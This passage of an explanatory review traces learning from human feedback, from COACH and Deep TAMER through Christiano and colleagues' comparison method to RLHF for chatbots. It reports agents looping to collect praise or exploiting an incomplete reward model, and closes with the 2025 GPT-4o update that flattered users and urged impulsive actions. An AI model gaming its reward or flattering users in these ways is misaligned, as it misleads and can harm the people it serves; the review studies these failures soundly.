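The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older actions lose weight in the trace. In the robot experiment described below, the agent acted every 33 milliseconds. With λ at 0.95, an action one second older than the latest one in the trace keeps about 21 per cent of its weight. With λ at 0.9999, it keeps 99.7 per cent, and an action a minute older keeps 83 per cent. COACH maintains several traces at once, and the trainer picks one by choosing which reward to send. A single button press can therefore apply to the last moment or to a whole performance.

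### COACH on a grid and on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulation. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid without stepping on a row of forbidden cells. Simulated trainers gave feedback in three ways, each suited to one of the algorithms, and the researchers ran every combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated trainer's reward | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
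|---|---|---|---|
| Task: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden cells | Learns the task | Can fail | Poor without a trace; reasonable with λ at 0.9, but slower than Q-learning |
| Action: as above, and +1 for each correct action | Performs badly, because it loops to collect praise | Best, by a small margin | Good |
| Improvement: the advantage | Slow; 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improve | Best |

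COACH was the only one of the three to do reasonably well with every kind of trainer, although it needed a trace for the first. TAMER's result is harder to interpret because the paper prints its update as α × f, which adds each reward to a running total, while Knox and Stone's rule moves a prediction towards the reward. If the simulation used the printed rule, it tested a different algorithm. Shah, Halpern and colleagues ran a similar simulation with ten agents per condition in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). Their pseudocode for TAMER does compare rewards with predictions, and TAMER again had difficulty when the reward was the advantage.

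The second test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. A co-author trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that could send rewards of +1, −1 and +4, the last of which used the long trace. The designers wrote the image features by hand to pick out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
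- hiding from the ball
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in parts. For the back-and-forth behaviour, the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away from it, then separately learned to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, it alternated between them. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave one reward of +4, which reinforced the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

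TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It could not benefit from the reward at the end of the led approach because it credited only actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It also tended to forget old lessons as it learned new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues devised a case that shows why. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay still by giving a burst of rapid rewards, which TAMER adds together into one large reward, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

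Some invented numbers make the mechanism clear. Suppose that with both objects in view TAMER predicts a reward of 3 for staying and 2.6 for moving forward, and that each update moves a prediction a quarter of the way to the reward received. The trainer sends a reward of 1 for staying. The error is 1 − 3 = −2, so the prediction for staying drops to 2.5, below the prediction for moving forward. The trainer meant "yes, keep doing that", but TAMER treated the reward as a correction to an estimate that was too high. A trainer whose praise naturally fades will run into this problem often. (The rule printed for the grid comparison could not make this mistake, since adding a positive reward never lowers a total.)

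The robot study is a demonstration and reports no scores. Its one trainer knew how both algorithms worked and deliberately let praise fade, a habit that suits COACH. The study did not test how well people without professional animal-training experience would do.

Shah and colleagues later found that COACH is flawed because it ignores the discount factor, γ. For example, if going right earns 10 at once and going left earns 4 and then 10, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when γ is below 0.6. This can lead to a poor policy if the trainer gives the immediate reward of each step as feedback, or marks each action as right or wrong. In their abstract, Shah and colleagues extend the criticism to advantage feedback, but in their detailed analysis they accept the original argument that COACH should converge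 in that case.

The proposed fix, Episodic COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and lets the trace accumulate without decaying. Shah and colleagues prove that this version converges under all three kinds of reward if the trainer is consistent.

### Deep TAMER

Warnell and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, addressed a different limitation of TAMER, which had worked only when a designer supplied a short list of useful features, such as column heights in Tetris. They wanted an agent to learn the trainer's reward function directly from the screen of a video game. Two consecutive screens of 160 by 160 pixels contain 51,200 numbers, and a neural network that takes them as input has far too many parameters to learn from a few minutes of key presses. Deep TAMER addresses this problem in three ways.

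Deep TAMER first learns to compress images without the trainer's help. A program plays the game at random and records the screens. One network, the encoder, compresses each pair of screens to 100 numbers, and a second network learns to reconstruct the screens from those numbers. After this training, Deep TAMER keeps the encoder fixed and discards the second network. It then uses the trainer's rewards to train only a small network, with fewer than 2,000 parameters, that predicts the reward for each action from the 100 numbers.

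The second change is to the loss, the measure of error that the network tries to reduce. TAMER compares the reward h with the weighted sum of its predictions for all recent actions. Deep TAMER computes a separate error for each action:

loss = w × (Ĥ(s,a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives and three recent actions have weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Predictions of 4, 0 and 0 have a weighted sum of exactly 1, so TAMER finds no error in them, although none is right. Deep TAMER pulls all three towards 1. Warnell and colleagues think this is closer to what trainers mean, but it also labels actions that the trainer was not thinking about.

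Deep TAMER stores every reward, along with the actions it might refer to, in a replay buffer. TAMER learned from each reward once, whereas Deep TAMER learns from each new reward immediately and also from a random sample of the buffer every 10 time steps. Since trainers sent a reward about once every 25 steps, most updates reused old rewards. This saves the trainer effort, but it assumes that people judge an action the same way however well the agent is performing, which COACH rejects. If people's standards rise as the agent improves, the buffer mixes lenient early rewards with stricter later ones.

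### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player moves a bowler up or down, releases the ball, and can curve it once on its way to the pins. The maximum score is 270. Several deep reinforcement learning programs of the time reached only 35 to 70 after days of training, probably because the score changes rarely.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training an agent for 10 minutes, and then trained a new one for 15 minutes, sending about 1,000 rewards. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainers, and the other three matched them. Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Double DQN and A3C, two standard algorithms that learned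 from the game's score, also learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and published results show them still failing after 50 to 100 million steps. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best program, which had learned from human demonstrations. People can judge a throw more easily than they can make a good one, so a trainer's own skill does not limit the agent.

The comparison with TAMER does not show which of the changes mattered. A linear model is unlikely to learn much from raw pixels, so TAMER might have failed here regardless of its loss function or how it used old rewards. Warnell and colleagues tested one design choice separately, the assumed delay between an action and the trainer's response. They spread the credit evenly over actions from 0.2 to 4 seconds before each reward (0.28 to 4 in one passage of the paper). Eight other people trained agents using a distribution that Knox and Stone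 had suggested, with an average delay of about half a second, and those agents did worse.

The reason is that trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or the spin. The even distribution gives that period about 53 per cent of the credit, and the alternative less than 1 per cent. The delay also weakens the original argument for TAMER, that a person judges an action at once because they can foresee where it leads. The Bowling trainers were often reporting the result, and the wide window linked that result to earlier actions, which is part of what a discount factor does in ordinary reinforcement learning. It could do so only because a ball reaches the pins within seconds.

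Warnell and colleagues tested only one game and, apart from the delay, did not tune their settings, since every test needed more human trainers. Programs that learn from the score alone can now also play Bowling well. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports 260 points for the program MuZero, against about 161 for a human player. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the agent MEME scored 262 after 200 million frames, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives 250 for Dreamer after 200 million steps. But 200 million frames are about 39 days of continuous play, so Deep TAMER's 15 minutes still look very fast.

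### Later tests

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH with a pre-trained encoder and a replay buffer. It learned two tasks in Minecraft, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room, each in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 rewards. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it stopped frequently, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses but nearly always corrected itself. Two of the paper's authors were the trainers, and each task had only three to five trials, so this is weak evidence that Deep COACH is the better algorithm.

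In *CREW*, a larger study from Duke University, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) had 50 people train a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions, such as choosing any point on a map. When trained by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, it beat standard algorithms by about 10 points in a simplified bowling game and learned faster than those algorithms in a treasure hunt through a maze. It did no better than them in hide-and-seek, which suggests that it performs less well as tasks become more complex.

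The same laboratory then tried treating human reward as an ordinary reward again. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which trainers rate the agent continuously by moving a mouse. The program adds their ratings to the environmental reward and learns with a discount factor of 0.99. With 50 untrained trainers, its success rate in the maze games was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of the adapted Deep TAMER. This result does not refute Knox and Stone's warning about agents that loop to collect praise. The maze games lasted at most 15 seconds and penalized every step, both of which make looping less rewarding, and GUIDE also had an environmental reward that Deep TAMER did not use.

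Other researchers now accept that human reward depends on the agent's behaviour; *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, lists this among the properties of human feedback. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for it in the ratings from the 50 GUIDE trainers. They found that very similar clips of behaviour received widely different ratings, though less clearly in bowling, and suggest that trainers expected more as the agent improved. However, their plots do not show when each rating was given, so careless rating could produce the same pattern. Their remedy is to compare only clips from the same five seconds, when a trainer's standards have had little time to change, and to train the reward model on which clip got the higher rating. This works for either cause if the errors are not too large. When the ratings were of good quality, agents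 that continued learning from this model did better than those whose model predicted the ratings directly.

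## Christiano et al. (2017) and training from comparisons, up to 2026

COACH and Deep TAMER learned only while a person was watching, so the trainer's patience limited how much experience the agent could get. Deep reinforcement learning programs of the time often needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore separated the person's work from the agent's practice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared short clips of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learned from their answers, and the agent practised against the reward model with nobody watching. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, were thinking of tasks such as scrambling an egg, where anyone can recognise success but it is unclear how to write a reward function.

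### How the method works

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts. The reward model, a neural network, gives each step a score, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return from those scores.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
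3. The program refits the reward model to the answers.

People never give the reward model a number, so the program needs a formula that links scores to choices. Let R₁ be the sum of the model's scores over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The loss is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second, in which case the program adjusts the network to raise the scores in the second clip relative to those in the first. Statisticians call the formula for P the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Because people sometimes press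 the wrong key however obvious the answer is, Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps any prediction from rising above 0.95.

Unlike TAMER and COACH, the method does not have to estimate how long a trainer took to react, because each answer applies to a whole clip. It must still infer which of the clip's 15 to 60 steps made it better, which it can do only by fitting many comparisons at once. The reinforcement learning algorithm assigns credit over longer periods, and it used a discount factor of 0.995 for robots and 0.99 for Atari games.

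Discount factors that high had made earlier agents circle endlessly to collect praise. Comparisons alone do not remove this danger. Both clips are equally long, so adding 5 to the score of every step leaves P unchanged, and the answers cannot determine whether an ordinary step is worth +1 or −1. In a task that ends at a goal, an agent would delay finishing if each step were worth +1 and hurry if each were worth −1. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to an average of zero and, more importantly, removed the endings. A simulated robot that fell over carried on, and an Atari agent received no signal that a game had finished. They said they did this because an ending reveals information about the task, such as that falling is bad. But the change also resembles Knox and Stone's remedy in their 2013 maze, where reaching the water returned the agent to the start.

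To save labour, the program trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. It then drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to find informative questions, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Robots and Atari games

The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors made most of the comparisons, spending three to five seconds on each pair, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human work. They were instructed to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes.

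Each robotics task used 700 human comparisons. As a benchmark, Christiano and colleagues also had a program answer the questions, always preferring the clip with more environmental reward. With 700 of these perfect answers, the agents nearly matched agents that received the environmental reward directly, and with 1,400 they slightly outperformed them. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers were clearly more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

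The Atari games needed 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. Agents trained on the program's answers about matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never did on Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as those trained on the program's, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the agent with human feedback beat the standard algorithm A3C, which rarely overtakes another car by chance and so seldom learns that overtaking is rewarded. People preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking, so it could learn from its progress before it passed any cars.

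The researchers then taught three behaviours that had no reward function, giving the feedback themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play. The clips in 5,500 comparisons add up to about five hours, roughly 0.5 per cent of that time. For about 5,000 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues estimated costs of $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing, so reducing human time further would have brought little benefit.

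But people had to keep answering throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model learned only part of the task, and the agent could get high predicted reward without doing the rest. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced very long rallies. For the Atari games, the program kept only the latest 3,000 answers so that the model kept up with the agent's changing behaviour.

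The evidence that comparisons are better than scores is less complete. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores, but they report no measurements of this. When a program gave the labels instead, comparisons worked much better than exact scores for the robots, where the size of rewards varies widely, but neither was consistently better for Atari. The results with human feedback also come from only one run per task.

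### Comparison with the human-reward systems

| System | What the person judges | What the program takes the judgement to mean | Does the agent plan ahead? | Must the person watch live? | Experience and labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot | Its latest unprompted action | A reward to add up over time | Yes | Yes | 63,123 actions and 3,171 signals from 254 users over five months |
| Sophie's Kitchen | The last action, though players often meant the next one | A reward to add up over time | Yes | Yes | 816 actions per agent on average |
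| TAMER | A recent action | A label that a model learns to predict | No | Yes, until satisfied | Three games of Tetris |
| COACH | A recent action or a whole performance | The advantage of what the agent did | No, it relies on the trainer's foresight | Yes | Under two minutes per robot behaviour |
| Deep TAMER | Actions from the last four seconds | A label that a model learns to predict | No | Yes | 15 minutes and about 1,000 rewards |
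| Christiano and colleagues | Which of two short clips is better | Evidence about the sum of a hidden reward | Yes | No | 700 to 5,500 comparisons, 30 minutes to 5 hours of work, and up to 50 million steps |

Christiano and colleagues object that COACH learns only during episodes in which the trainer gives feedback, which they consider infeasible for Atari games that take thousands of hours to learn. They acknowledge that TAMER also learns a reward function, but say that its tasks were much simpler and its policies were quick to learn.

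Warnell and colleagues replied in the Deep TAMER paper. The comparison method, they say, needs a simulator running in the background and about 10 million steps of practice while the person is giving feedback. A physical robot may have no simulator, and that much practice requires very powerful hardware. Deep TAMER learned in real time on the equivalent of a consumer laptop. Its 15 minutes of Bowling, at 20 steps a second, come to about 18,000 steps. (Deep TAMER did use a simulator beforehand, to collect images for its encoder.)

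Both objections are fair, but they concern different tasks. Bowling repeats one short action and shows the result within seconds, so a trainer can teach all of it in 15 minutes. A backflip requires finely timed control of several joints, which the agent must discover by practice. Neither paper tested the other's method, and Bowling was not among the seven Atari games, so the results do not show which method would do better on the same task.

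### Where the method came from

One might see the comparison method as a descendant of TAMER, which learned a model of human judgement nine years earlier. Christiano and colleagues cite this work.

But Christiano and colleagues describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, *APRIL* (2012) and *Programming by Feedback* (2014, with Jean-Christophe Souplet). Those systems also learned a reward function from a person's preferences and then optimised it. In them, the person judged whole runs of behaviour, and the problems were small ones in which a designer could supply the features. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human labour.

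Christiano et al. took the idea of asking a person to choose between two stretches of behaviour from a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. That paper tested its method only on simulated answers and assumed that the reward measured closeness to some unknown target policy. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues had meanwhile studied the general problem of learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. *APRIL* cites an earlier paper on the subject that Fürnkranz co-wrote.

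The case for preference-based reinforcement learning as the main ancestor of Christiano et al. (2017) is much stronger than the case for TAMER. The paper shares with TAMER a learned model of what the person wants, but Akrour's work also had one, so this feature doesn't favour either account. The use of comparisons, the choice of which questions to ask, and the paper's own statement all point to the preference literature. TAMER is better described as an earlier and largely separate discovery that an agent can learn from a model of human judgement. The two lines met later, when Knox and Stone themselves began to study learning from preferences.

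### From clips to chatbot replies

The 2017 method became a baseline for later robotics research. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a successor called PEBBLE. A PEBBLE agent explores before asking for any comparisons, so that its behaviour is varied, because people have little basis for choosing between clips of a robot moving at random. PEBBLE also rescores all of the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from it. PEBBLE did better in most tasks, but both methods often did badly when the simulated teacher comparing the clips gave some wrong answers.

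The method had its largest effect on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare replies to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write replies that score highly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, trace the preference formula through a 2019 project on summarising text to InstructGPT, ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The approach suits text for the same reason it suits backflips. A reader can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to define a good summary.

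To apply the formula, developers treat the conversation so far as the state and the entire reply as a single action. Each "clip" is then one step long, and R₁ and R₂ are the scores of two replies. Training maximises the score of the next reply and ignores later turns, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 and makes it as myopic across turns as TAMER. Within a reply, the algorithm can assign credit among the tokens, the small pieces of text that the language model writes, but the reward model gives its only reward after the last token.

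Suppose a user reports a software error. One reply guesses at a fix, and another asks which version the user has installed. The question may lead to a much better answer on the next turn, but the training does not reward it for that answer. The question will score higher than the guess only if the people who compared such replies foresaw its value and the reward model learned this from their comparisons.

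Knox and colleagues call the zero discount factor an unexplained decision, because reward in a task with many steps is supposed to add up over time. A practical reason may be that the program would have to predict what the user will write next to plan across several turns, but not to produce a single reply.

Knox and colleagues then ask why such training works so well, and their answer is close to TAMER's original justification. They propose that people choosing between clips judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available, a quantity called regret, rather than adding up the rewards they see. Imagine an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being chosen. The steps towards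 the goal have no regret, but the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. If regret replaces total reward, the formula gives the better clip a probability of 0.98, which is much closer to what most people would choose.

If people do judge by regret, RLHF learns the optimal advantage, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), rather than a reward. Both terms assume that the agent acts perfectly afterwards. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then the right policy, because the score already includes the effect on later turns, and the discount factor makes no difference. The optimal advantage stays the same as the agent improves, unlike the advantage in COACH, which depends on the agent's current policy.

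This interpretation does not change the training code for language models, so better chatbots would not be evidence for it. Knox and most of the same colleagues had reported in 2022 that regret predicts human preferences better than total reward does. The 2023 experiments used small grid worlds and simulated preferences, and did not test how people compare chatbot replies.

Knox and colleagues did show that the old trouble with loops can return if a designer mistakes a learned advantage for a reward and has the agent add it up over time. Small errors can then give a loop a positive total, and the agent will never finish. In 75 of 1,080 runs, using the learned advantage as a reward gave a different result from taking the action with the highest advantage. In 73 of those 75, the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which approach would do better. Knox and colleagues suggest that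 this problem may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length, as Christiano's group did.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Numerical human reward remained in use after comparisons became the main method. In games, the GUIDE system of 2024 still learned from live ratings, although its 2025 successor, Pref-GUIDE, converted them into comparisons. At a much larger scale, ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is close to what Cobot's users did with hugs and spanks, since one person approves or disapproves of a single action without comparing it to another. However, the developers use the votes later, and the voters are customers who may not be thinking about training at all.

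On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the problem.

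The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes and the votes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. TAMER could be myopic because its trainers were supposed to have the long-term result in mind, but a user who enjoys a flattering reply may not be thinking about the long term.

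Comparisons would not necessarily have prevented this. OpenAI tests new models on a small group of users and looks at their side-by-side preferences as well as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in the trial of this update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
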